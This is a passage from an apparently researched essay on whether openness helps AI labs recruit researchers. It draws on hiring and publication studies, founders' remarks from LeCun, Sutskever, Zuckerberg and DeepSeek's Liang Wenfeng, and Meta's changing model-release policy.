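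Even a fixed share might not be enough, because the gaps between rival offers can be much wider than 18%. Suppose an open lab offers a researcher $2 million a year and a closed one offers $10 million. A researcher who wanted the median 18% more pay to give up publishing would accept secrecy for anything above $2.36 million. Only a researcher who wanted at least five times as much pay would choose the open lab. Such a researcher would probably resemble the few who told Sauermann and Roach that almost no amount of pay would make them give up publishing.

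## What hiring and publication records show about AI firms

If AI researchers value publishing as much as the biologists and PhD candidates did, companies that are short of researchers should publish more. Job adverts, employment records and lists of conference papers make it possible to check this, and they cover far more people than the surveys did.

### Whether firms publish more when they are hiring

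Nur Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* is the most direct test. "Appropriation" is economists' term for keeping the profit from one's own inventions. The paper combines 200 million job posts with 1.1 million publications from the American AI industry. *The Big Reveal*, mentioned earlier, is a 2022 version of the same work, listed under the spelling "Ahmad" in the seminar notice.

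A company that is doing well hires more scientists and has more research to publish, so its job posts and papers would both increase even if no scientist cared about publishing. Counts of the two are therefore weak evidence on their own that firms publish in order to recruit. To deal with this, Ahmed uses differences in firms' exposure to AI, which is roughly how much the technology matters to their business, and assumes that exposure affects a firm's publications only by making it need AI staff. Suppose two firms are alike except that AI matters more to one of them, and that this firm posts 100 more AI jobs and publishes ten more papers. Under Ahmed's assumption, the need to hire caused all ten extra papers, or one for every ten jobs.

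Ahmed found that recruiting increased the number of AI papers a firm published, but mainly in the fields where it was hiring. A firm looking for computer-vision scientists would publish more on computer vision but little more on language. In the 2022 version, the effect was also stronger when firms wanted people with PhDs. We'd expect this if firms use papers to attract particular scientists, since a firm that only wanted a reputation for cleverness could publish in any field.

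However, the new recruits may have written the extra papers, since computer-vision scientists write about computer vision and people with PhDs write more papers than people without them. The papers would then be a result of successful recruitment, not its cause. The firm still allowed the recruits to publish, perhaps because they had insisted on it, which would fit Ahmed's view that scarce scientists have more bargaining power. But papers can only have attracted recruits who read them before applying.

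Exposure to AI might also lead firms to publish for reasons unrelated to hiring. Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Publishing to Coordinate*, propose that a company's AI papers show its suppliers that it is committed to the technology, which makes them more willing to adopt it too. A company that depends heavily on AI would have more reason to show this commitment, even in a year when it hired nobody. Their proposal explains less clearly why such a company would publish more when its job adverts asked for PhDs.

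Firms seem willing to give away information to hire people. George Mason University's *In Silicon Valley, human capital trumps intellectual capital* (2024) describes research on job adverts by the accounting professor Yi Cao and three co-authors. Companies in fierce technological competition put more detail in their adverts, at the risk of revealing trade secrets, even though companies usually disclose less when competition is fierce. However, an advert reveals much less than a research paper.

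### Which papers firms choose to publish

Ahmed also used machine learning to estimate the commercial value of firms' papers, and found that firms balance recruiting against leakage by publishing work that is less commercially valuable. The 2022 version also reports that a shortage of scientists did not increase the number of projects that firms disclosed in both a patent and a paper. Firms tend to patent what they hope to profit from, so the extra papers probably came from other projects.

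This supports the recruiting claim, because firms that need scientists give them more of something they want, though perhaps not much more. A lab under pressure to hire might publish 60 papers a year instead of 40 and still withhold the three that its rivals would most like to read. Those three may be the work of the scientists who are hardest to replace, who would then be the least likely to get permission to publish.

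Companies publish some valuable work. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Wu, 2023), a study of computer scientists with PhDs, matched about 24% of papers by company authors to a patent application from around the same time, compared with 5% of papers by academics. The matched papers also received more citations. This is compatible with Ahmed's result, which concerns the additional papers firms publish when they are hiring. It also fits Gans and colleagues' argument that a patent makes publishing safer.

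### What changes when a researcher joins a company

Publication lists are a poor way to follow researchers into industry because many of them stop publishing. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) instead links papers to US Census Bureau employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, but industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Industry's share of AI patents was 95%.

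Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left a university for industry with researchers who moved between universities, matching them on age, field and year. Three years later, those who had gone to industry were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group and obtaining more than six times as many patents. But their chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points, while their chance of publishing a paper fell by 30 points, or about a third.

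"Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks, and some of these jobs probably involved no research. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) covers only six large technology companies: Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. It compares people who had published at computer science conferences and then joined one of the six with those who took a tenure-track university post. Five years after the move, the company group was publishing about 57% fewer papers a year relative to the university group. The drop was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers.

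They roughly estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because of these moves, but warn that this figure would be too high if researchers write more than usual just before a move to impress employers. After joining the six companies, researchers became less likely to write anything that others cited, but more likely to write an AI paper in the top tenth by citations. The researchers may have had better resources for a few large projects, or their employers may have approved only the papers that would bring the most attention.

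The drop in papers shows that a great many AI researchers accept jobs in which they will publish far less. They may care little about publishing, or they may be getting something they care about more. The drop doesn't show that companies forbade publication, since someone building a product has less time to write and some scientists are happy to stop.

Pay is an obvious possible explanation. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the top 1% of industry researchers each earned at least $1.94 million in 2021, compared with at least $392,000 for the top 1% at universities (both in 2015 dollars). The gap of about $1.5 million was five times as large as in 2001. The true gap is probably larger, because the records leave out stock options that employees have not yet exercised.

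Very little of that $1.5 million can be compensation for giving up publication. Companies and universities also differ in teaching duties, job security and computing power, and the best-paid people in each may not be equally skilled. The pay rise that comes with a move is a better guide. AI researchers who left for industry ended up earning 63% more relative to those who changed universities, compared with 23% for scientists in general. Most of that difference probably reflects demand for AI researchers' skills, since they are unlikely to dislike industry so much more than other scientists do. Stern's discount of about 25% for biologists looks modest beside that difference.

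Besiroglu and colleagues, who compared code release at NeurIPS, also found that papers with a larger share of company authors were less likely to come with code. A researcher who moves to a company may therefore write fewer papers and share less of the work behind each one.

### How papers help firms find researchers

Miserocchi and colleagues tested how much a paper helps its authors get hired. They used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that makes public its accepted papers, rejected submissions and reviewers' scores. They studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020.

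Luck plays a large part in whether a conference accepts a paper. ICLR accepted more than 80% of papers with an average score above 6.5 out of 10 and rejected most of those below 5, but the outcome was less predictable for papers in between. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS that Miserocchi and colleagues cite, 60% of accepted papers were rejected when a different editor handled them. Two researchers with equally good papers can therefore get different decisions, and if their careers then diverge, those decisions are a plausible cause.

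Accepted authors still differed from rejected ones on average, so the economists gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in reviewers' scores, education, past publications and past jobs. They also left out anyone already at one of the six large companies. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points after two to three years. Among students and postdocs, the increase reached 9.4 percentage points after three years. Some of the effect may reflect better papers, since reviewers still scored the rejected papers 0.38 points lower on average after the weighting.

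Firms that sponsor the ICLR conference each pay between $5,000 and $100,000 for a booth and the chance to hold recruiting events. Within a year of the conference, students and postdocs with an accepted paper were about one percentage point more likely to work for one of the smaller sponsors. They were no more likely to join companies that had sponsored the conference only in other years, so meeting recruiters in person probably helped.

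The rejected papers were also public, so the comparison measures the value of conference acceptance, not disclosure. A researcher whose employer blocks a paper completely probably loses more than one whose paper is rejected.

Studies of career moves also suggest that companies look for researchers with a strong public record. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, traced moves from universities to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook and found that highly cited researchers were more likely to move. A 2025 paper cited in the essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* gives a more extreme estimate. In its model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

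A company that publishes nothing can still benefit from the openness of universities and rival labs when it recruits. It can send recruiters to a conference, read everyone else's papers and make offers to the best authors.

### Why publishing can cost a firm its staff

Recruiters at other companies can see a company's papers. Wu matched more than 40,000 computer scientists with PhDs to their LinkedIn profiles, papers and patent applications. At companies outside the same six, people with a new paper but no matching patent application were 3.5 percentage points (27%) more likely to change employer in the next year than similar colleagues without a paper. They were also 51% more likely to move to one of the six. In a later version of the study, Wu reports that computer scientists who publish are twice as likely as similar colleagues to move to a top technology firm the next year.

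Patents can be used to check whether recruiters respond to public information. A patent application normally stays secret for 18 months, during which only the current employer knows that the work behind a paper was valuable enough to patent. During that period, researchers with such papers were less likely to leave than researchers whose papers had no patent application. Once the applications became public, they were more likely to leave, and 35% more likely to go to one of the six companies.

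Losing staff to rivals is another cost of openness, in addition to leakage. In the earlier example, a lab with 100 researchers saved $5 million a year on pay. If all 100 published and Wu's estimate applied, the lab would lose three or four extra people a year. Replacing them at $2 million each, the figure used in another example, would cost about $7 million, more than the lab saved.

The largest companies seem not to have lost more scientists by letting them publish. Miserocchi and colleagues found no clear link between publishing an AI paper and leaving one of these six companies. Until recently few employers could outbid them, so they could let their scientists become famous without much risk of losing them. This may partly explain why companies such as Google and Meta were so relaxed about publication for so long. If so, they would have had more reason for secrecy once newer labs could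 match their pay, even if the research itself had not changed.

Publication also gives researchers more influence inside a lab, because papers bring outside offers. When a lab restricts publication, its senior scientists keep their reputations, but younger ones have fewer ways to earn one. If the restriction lasts several years, fewer people at the lab will have the influence to challenge it.

### Computing power and company topics

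Researchers may also join companies for resources that universities lack. Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with company authors at NeurIPS in 2021 reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams'. Academic labs' share of the largest models fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.

Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, examined how those resources affect research by studying 3,965 AI researchers who had held university and company posts at the same time. Papers at leading AI conferences averaged 115 citations with company involvement and 38 without it. Much of that gap exists because companies hire people who would be highly cited anywhere, so Yue compared papers that the same person wrote in the same year, some with company colleagues and some with university colleagues. Papers with company involvement still received 12% to 44% more citations,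 depending on the method.

These researchers also changed topics when they worked with company colleagues, writing more on computer science, engineering and language processing, and less on medicine, biochemistry and physics. Yue's example is Joelle Pineau, who was both a professor at McGill University and a leader of Facebook's AI lab. In 2018 Pineau's papers with university colleagues included one on adapting cancer treatment in mice and another on controlling a smart wheelchair, while a paper with industry colleagues dealt with reinforcement learning, a general method of training AI systems by reward. Pineau explained joining Facebook by saying that so much AI research took place in industry that a leading AI scientist had to "cross over".

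Yue presents the citation result as a correlation, partly because firms may suppress some papers. Published papers will overstate the quality of a company's research if it blocks its weaker papers, and understate it if it blocks its best ones. The effect was also larger at companies with more resources, but Yue measured resources by counting the other papers the company published that year. A high count could mean that a company was rich or that it was unusually open.

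Researchers who left universities altogether seem to have fared less well than those in Yue's study, who kept a university post where they could still choose their own topics. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that citations to the work of those who left rose after the move but that the rise later faded. A later article by the same group, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), reports that these researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential.

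Joint posts at a company and a university are relevant to both claims about openness. Yue notes that senior AI researchers were scarce enough to negotiate working arrangements that suited them. Someone who keeps a university post can leave the company easily, which should make any objection to secrecy more credible. But the company can restrict its own papers and point out that the researcher can still publish at the university.

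### Three reasons why hiring and publishing rise together

Suppose a company hires 50 more AI scientists over two years and publishes 100 more papers. Its hiring and publication records would look much the same under three different explanations. The company may have relaxed its publication review, which attracted scientists who wanted to publish. Its recruiters may have read conference papers and hired the best authors, who then kept writing. Or the company may have had a good year and spent the money on computers and salaries, which brought in more people and produced more research.

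If a company stopped publishing, the effect on its hiring would depend on how it recruits. Hiring would suffer if scientists had joined for the openness. A company that used other people's papers to find talent could carry on as before, as long as universities and other labs kept publishing. A company that attracts people with money and computing power would also lose little, apart from the few recruits for whom publishing was the deciding factor.

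Miserocchi and colleagues have good evidence that companies use papers to spot people, because near-random decisions about which papers to accept changed who was hired. The evidence that money and computing power attract researchers is also strong, though less direct. Akcigit and colleagues found that after 2017 young researchers' moves from universities to large, established companies rose by 46%, while moves to other firms stayed flat. They link this to the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published that year and that works best with a lot of data and computing power. However, they counted firms as established only if they were at least 20 years old. Meta, founded in 2004, would have been too young throughout, and Google reached that age only in 2018, which might explain some of the rise.

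Ahmed's study comes closest to isolating the effect of openness, because it starts from firms' need for staff. But it shows what firms did when they wanted scientists, not whether openness led any scientist to accept an offer. Jurowetzki and colleagues mention the freedom to publish as one of several possible attractions of industry. A more convincing test would follow one lab as it tightened its publication rules and check whether it lost more candidates with long publication lists to more open rivals, while other candidates accepted its offers as often as before.

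### What the records miss about 2025 and 2026

The records stop too early for that test. Akcigit and colleagues have earnings data up to 2021, but they compare output before and after a move only for moves made between 2004 and 2018. The career histories that Miserocchi and colleagues used end in 2023, and Yue's citation results cover papers published before 2018. Google DeepMind's six-month delay and FAIR's stricter publication review both became public in 2025. The large drop in papers after a move to industry therefore dates from a period when the big labs were relatively open, and it could well be larger for people who have joined since.

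The choice of companies is also out of date. The six in the study by Miserocchi and colleagues do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so a scientist who left Google for OpenAI would count as having left the top firms. Combining the six hides differences between them. If researchers who joined Meta kept publishing while those who joined a more secretive company stopped, the average would show only a moderate fall. Pay has changed even more. In 2021, $1.94 million put a researcher in the top 1%, but that is tiny compared with the largest pay packages of 2025.

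More recent data of the same kind would still leave gaps. Publication records don't show that a lab held a paper back for six months, since the paper eventually appears like any other, and they omit papers that a lab blocks. None of these studies tracks whether companies release their models' weights. The studies that follow individuals, like the surveys, find people through published papers or doctoral dissertations, so they would miss anyone a closed lab hired who had neither.

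## What lab founders have said about openness and recruiting

Hiring and publication records show what companies did but rarely why. Lab founders have given reasons in interviews and in private messages that later became public. They usually had something to gain from talking about openness, because researchers they hoped to hire might be listening. A founder's claim that openness attracts scientists is therefore only weak evidence that it does, but it is better evidence of what the founder believed, especially if the remark was private or awkward to admit.

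### LeCun's terms at Facebook

In December 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor whose research had helped to start the boom in AI, to run its new lab. According to Business Insider's *Facebook Just Hired A Man Who Teaches Computers To Think*, he would run the lab part time, keep teaching part time at the university and oversee a partnership between Facebook and the university's data science centre. The NYU Center for Data Science announced that the lab would have teams in New York, London and California, so he could do both jobs without moving to Facebook's headquarters.

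FAIR's openness came out of Yann LeCun's wider freedom to run the lab. In TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), LeCun recalled that Facebook had attracted him with the opportunity and "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise the lab as he thought best. He immediately made open research its cornerstone. By 2020 FAIR was publishing almost all of its papers and releasing most of its code, datasets and tools.

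That freedom did not commit Facebook to keep publishing under a different director or after a change in its business, though LeCun's university post gave him a strong bargaining position.

It is hard to tell how much openness mattered to LeCun's own decision. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) reported that the partnership was meant to exploit Facebook's huge store of data, which a university researcher would have struggled to get otherwise.

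### Why LeCun thought leakage cost Facebook little

LeCun told TNW that a scientist's currency is "intellectual impact on the community". If a company tells the best scientists that they can't talk about their work, he said, "they're not going to join". This is too strong as a general rule, because many AI researchers have taken jobs in which they publish far less. LeCun was also Facebook's chief AI scientist then, and the interview promoted his lab. But he was talking about the best scientists, and he had been hiring them for nearly seven years.

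The interviewer asked whether rivals might steal the lab's secrets, and LeCun said that would be fine. He thought a technology's value to Facebook depended on the company's ability to deploy it in its own services. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a new method makes Facebook's feed slightly better at choosing posts and brings in an extra $500 million a year. A rival without a social network could copy the method perfectly and make only $5 million from it, so publishing it would cost Facebook very little.

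LeCun also thought that secrecy would not give Facebook much of a lead. He said Facebook was never more than a few months ahead of Google on any particular technology, and the main difficulty was that nobody yet had the science to build the products Facebook wanted. Publishing would help the whole field develop that science sooner. He gave the example of FAIR's 2014 paper on memory networks, which help a model retain facts for answering questions. DeepMind had been working on a very similar idea and posted its own paper three days later. If FAIR had kept its paper secret, Facebook would have gained almost nothing and the researchers would have lost the credit for being first.

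Both arguments depend on Facebook's business at the time. A company that earns money from advertising loses little by giving away a method that improves its adverts. But if a company sells access to a model, a rival who obtains the weights can sell the same thing, and a lead of a few months may decide which model customers choose. LeCun's later remark that unpublished research isn't science suggests that he held openness as a principle. Someone with that principle who has to persuade an employer will naturally talk about the employer's interests, so these arguments probably reflect what Facebook's leaders would accept more than why LeCun wanted to publish.

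### Zuckerberg on open release and hiring

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, went to the NeurIPS conference in 2013 to persuade researchers to join FAIR, according to a Meta post for the lab's tenth anniversary. The post's author, who had joined six years earlier, named openness among the qualities that first drew them to the lab, and also mentioned the chance to work with the best researchers in the world. This is useful testimony from a recruit, but it appeared in a company's celebration of its own lab.

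Zuckerberg made his best-known promise about openness in January 2024. According to Nover in *Why Meta opened up*, Zuckerberg said Meta wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in every field, and to "open source it responsibly" so that everyone could benefit. He gave the public good as his reason and did not cite hiring. In the same announcement he said Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips by the end of the year, which many researchers would have found at least as attractive as openness.

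Hiring appears to have mattered more in the decision to release Llama a year earlier. Nover writes that LeCun proposed the release and that Meta's lawyers warned it could cause trouble with regulators. In Nover's account, Zuckerberg sided with LeCun because ChatGPT was getting most of the attention and he urgently wanted talent, publicity and enthusiasm from investors. This is a journalist's account of Zuckerberg's motives, not Zuckerberg's own. If it is right, a senior researcher won an argument about releasing a model, which is unusual, but at a time when Meta was behind and had little to lose.

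### Sutskever's email on recruitment

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit lab. Emails that came out during its later legal fight with co-founder Elon Musk show how much the launch was about hiring. In November, co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that the announcement should appeal to the research community "or at least the subset we want to hire". Two weeks later, Musk reminded co-founder Sam Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In his draft, Musk promised to spread AI technology as widely as possible and admitted that the pay would be low compared with other offers.

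On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk to object. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record. Hassabis had seen OpenAI's founders praising open-source AI in interviews, and he warned that it would not solve the problem of safety and might increase the danger. He included a link to an essay called *Should AI Be Open?*

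Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very suddenly. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that releases everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

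This email is much stronger evidence than an interview would be that Sutskever's support for openness was conditional. He was writing to his fellow founders, whom he had no need to recruit. He would have had good reason not to say the same thing in public, because it might have put off recruits who came for the openness. He also wrote it weeks after the launch, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, so it can't be an excuse invented later to justify closing. He described openness as serving a purpose and expected it to end. Someone who thought secrecy was wrong in itself would not have called it "totally OK" to withhold the science.

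Sutskever's support for openness was contingent, but not necessarily cynical. He gave safety as the reason for sharing less, didn't mention profit, and may have sincerely wanted everyone to benefit from the result. Musk's "Yup" is weak evidence of his own views. He clearly didn't object, but he may have been agreeing mainly with the point about safety. The email shows that Sutskever was confident openness worked as a recruiting tool, but it doesn't prove that it did.

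OpenAI didn't hide the possibility that openness would end. In March 2016 Brockman drafted replies to a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be in the longer term, for example if a technology was dangerous. He explained the current openness by its benefit to the world and didn't mention recruitment. When OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in a public post about its dispute with Musk, it replaced the clause about recruitment with an ellipsis. The emails it released still included the clause, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* printed it in full. OpenAI may have cut the clause simply because the post was about what Musk had agreed to, but it was the part most relevant to researchers who joined in 2016.

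### What OpenAI paid while it was open

Openness and the mission may have attracted OpenAI's first staff, but the founders' decisions about pay show that they did not trust these to keep staff from leaving for a rich competitor. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone there. He told Musk that the staff were all motivated by the mission, but proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year anyway. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to the $175,000 salaries it had offered the founding team, and asked each of them to promise to ignore counteroffers.

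Some recruits still gave up a lot of money. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that FAIR had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a member of OpenAI's founding team, about $1.25 million a year. FAIR also published freely, so openness can't explain why Zaremba preferred OpenAI. He might have cared about the non-profit structure, the mission or his colleagues.

Another detail in Brockman's email fits LeCun's claim better. He wrote that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash and that he didn't think anyone good was accepting. Apple's reputation for secrecy may have been the problem, but Brockman didn't give a reason, and he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's recruits.

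### DeepSeek before outside investment

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek and at first funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In July 2024 he gave an interview to a Chinese business publication, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect its position if it gave its innovations away. Liang replied that open source and publishing papers "do not cost us anything". He said that technical people feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He added that it earned DeepSeek respect and made the company attractive.

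He also argued that secrecy offers only temporary protection, since even OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up. In his view, DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning and knew how to innovate. If he is right, openness can be good business even when it helps competitors, because a lab would soon lose its secrets anyway and its team is far more valuable.

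Yet when the interviewer asked how such a quiet company stayed the first choice for people working on language models, Liang said that the best people want to work on the hardest problems, and didn't mention openness. Openness was evidently one attraction among several, and perhaps not the main one.

Liang had little reason to flatter investors in 2024, because DeepSeek had none from outside. He said that the company would not become closed and had no plans to raise money in the short term. Less than two years later, in 2026, DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) from Tencent and others. Sinocism (2026) describes this as a break with Liang's principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization". Liang supplied 20 billion yuan of it himself, so the outsiders gained less influence than if they had supplied the full amount.

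### What Liang told the investors

Liang spoke to investors for almost four hours in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published it as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), but warned that it was produced with speech-recognition software and AI editing, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Investors confirmed it to the *National Business Daily*, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026). The main arguments are therefore probably genuine, though the exact wording may not be.

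Here Liang was speaking to investors rather than magazine readers. Investors want a return, so telling them that a company won't maximise its profits is an odd way to win them over, which makes the talk more believable. But Liang was in a strong enough position to be frank. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) cites an investor who turned the deal down as saying that DeepSeek had invited only a few institutions and imposed many restrictions on them. Liang also doesn't seem to have expected a wider audience, since ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the leak made him angry enough to pause a new funding round.

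In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's vision requires open source and that he could not have organised people without that vision. He says giving things away makes the staff feel they have achieved something and holds them together. He contrasts this with Zhipu, a Chinese competitor that he thinks releases its models reluctantly. The argument has shifted since 2024 from hiring people to keeping the ones he already has.

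Liang also gave investors a more careful commercial argument than his 2024 claim that openness costs nothing. DeepSeek sells access to its models on its own hardware, at a price that recovers the cost of the hardware in about ten months. Over five years the hardware would earn back its cost six times, which is probably what Liang means by a sixfold profit. He says openness does no harm at that price, because other companies that download the weights can't run the models cheaply enough to compete. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, openness would hurt it, because a competitor could charge less and settle for twentyfold.

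As an invented example, if a task costs DeepSeek $1 to run and it charges $6, a competitor using the same weights at a cost of $6 makes nothing. If DeepSeek charged $100, the competitor could charge $20, take the customers and still make $14 on each task. Like LeCun, Liang is relying on rivals being worse at using what his lab releases. That advantage could shrink, perhaps partly because others can learn from DeepSeek's papers how to cut their costs.

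Liang attributes DeepSeek's low price to restraint, and says that customers would use almost as much if it doubled. But because the model is open, they could switch to another company running it. DeepSeek may therefore have less freedom to raise its prices than he suggests, and openness may explain some of the restraint.

### How DeepSeek kept its staff and its release policy

The stability of his team was the one interest Liang would not compromise on. In 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, an edited version of the talk, he calls losing people the biggest risk DeepSeek faced and says the funding round had greatly reduced it because staff had received valuable stock options. He thought that if the most important and longest-serving employees stayed, others would stay even for less money, since they wanted to work somewhere that could achieve AGI. DeepSeek had been open throughout, so openness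 alone had not removed the risk. Like OpenAI's founders in 2015, Liang turned to money when he worried about losing people.

He also said that his authority depends on consensus and that he can only push through what his staff agree with. As evidence of what they wanted, he described cutting the price of the V4 model to a quarter, after which many employees cheered in the company's group chat. If this is accurate, DeepSeek's researchers could resist a decision to abandon openness. But this is the founder's own description of his power, and his example is a decision that both he and the staff liked.

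DeepSeek's releases had so far matched Liang's words. In August 2026, after the funding round, ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek had released every model since R1, its breakthrough of early 2025, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. This record is stronger evidence than a promise, but it is little evidence of how outside money affects the company. V4 was already on sale when Liang spoke to the investors in May, so most of the record comes from the years when he was paying for everything himself.

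Liang Wenfeng's commitment to openness may have weakened slightly. In 2024 he said flatly that DeepSeek would not go closed source. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports him telling investors that the company was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open source. This is weak evidence of a change, because it rests on one cautious word in a machine-made transcript. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) also reports that he ruled out releasing a weaker model while keeping a stronger one inside the company, a compromise that would let a lab keep calling itself open.

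### When openness was supposed to end

Founders at all three labs thought that openness helped them attract or keep researchers, but they disagreed about when it should end. Sutskever expected to share less as powerful AI got closer. Zuckerberg promised to release AGI itself, which Sutskever thought a lab should be prepared to withhold, although the word "responsibly" in Zuckerberg's promise left him some room to hold back. LeCun named no end point in 2020, but his reasons for openness would no longer have applied once Facebook had a model that competitors could sell. Liang expects DeepSeek to stay open as long as it accepts a moderate profit margin.

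Sutskever's private email was a more accurate forecast than Zuckerberg's public pledge. OpenAI became less open, as Sutskever had expected, while Meta's flagship models went closed in 2026, about two years after Zuckerberg had promised the opposite. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a researcher choosing between labs would probably learn more by asking what would make openness go against each lab's interests than by comparing their promises.

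Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that DeepSeek was still a company and had to survive, according to the translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put all its effort into selling access to its models, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company. DeepSeek would then depend on income that competitors could take by running its open weights more cheaply.

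## Meta's release policy from 2013 to 2026

Meta has changed its release policy several times since 2013, with Mark Zuckerberg in charge throughout. Its history is therefore a rough test of why labs stay open. If researchers' norms kept Meta open, it should have stayed open while it employed people like Yann LeCun, even once secrecy looked profitable, and closed after they left. If commercial interest decided the policy, it should have changed with Meta's business, whoever worked there. Both explanations predict openness when it does little harm to the business, so Meta's most open years are the least useful for choosing between them.

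### FAIR's first nine years

FAIR published freely from the start, as LeCun had intended. Its best-known release was PyTorch, a set of programming tools for building neural networks. It came out in 2017, and universities and rival companies soon adopted it. In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation outside the company, a step that is harder to reverse than an informal promise to let scientists publish.

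Meta was more careful about releasing weights. In May 2022 it released OPT, a family of language models with up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It published the code and the engineers' logbook of the largest training run, including the crashes. But researchers had to apply for the largest model's weights, and Meta did not allow commercial use of them.

FAIR's scientists wanted to publish in these years, and LeCun's policy let them. Facebook lost little by it, as LeCun had argued, and it gained when outsiders improved PyTorch or when job candidates already knew how to use it. A company that cared only about profit could have chosen the same policy, so the period shows at most that Zuckerberg would let a scientist set the rules as long as they did Facebook little harm.

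### How Llama's weights became public

The first Llama models also came from FAIR. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights for non-commercial use to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use too.

LeCun probably had more influence over the decision to release Llama than over any later decision about Meta's main models. In Nover's account, LeCun proposed the release, and Zuckerberg sided with him against the company's lawyers because Meta needed talent and publicity. Meta might never have considered giving away such an expensive model if a respected scientist hadn't argued for it, but Zuckerberg seems to have agreed for business reasons. If so, the policy would last only as long as those reasons did.

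Llama 2's licence also seems to have been written with competitors in mind. Any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the model, which in practice affected a handful of the largest technology companies, such as Google. That restriction makes sense for a company that wants outside developers to use its models without helping its main rivals, but not for one that thinks science belongs to everybody.

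In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Two years after the letter, Meta started selling access itself, which weakened Zuckerberg's argument.

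### Product teams and Meta Superintelligence Labs

FAIR soon lost control of Llama. Within days of the first release, Zuckerberg set up a product group for generative AI, which led the later versions. In January 2024, he moved FAIR closer to that group in the same announcement in which he promised to open source AGI responsibly. FAIR's scientists still had a lot of say over their own papers, but people whose main job was to build products now controlled the models Meta was famous for.

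This matters for the control claim because the researchers who cared most about openness lost influence over the release of model weights well before Meta restricted their papers. Nobody had to overrule them, because the valuable work moved to another part of the company, where Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, could decide what to release.

Zuckerberg announced a more selective approach in July 2025. In an essay on "personal superintelligence", by which he meant very powerful AI that serves each person's own goals, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced because of new safety concerns. He told investors the same day that Meta had never released everything and expected to keep releasing leading open models, but that some models had become too big for most outsiders to use, so sharing them might mainly help competitors. LeCun had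 told TNW five years earlier that it would be fine if competitors copied FAIR's work.

Safety and competition are both reasons to withhold the most capable models, so it is hard to tell how much weight Zuckerberg gave each. But the competitive reason applied to models Meta could already build, while his safety concern was about systems that did not yet exist.

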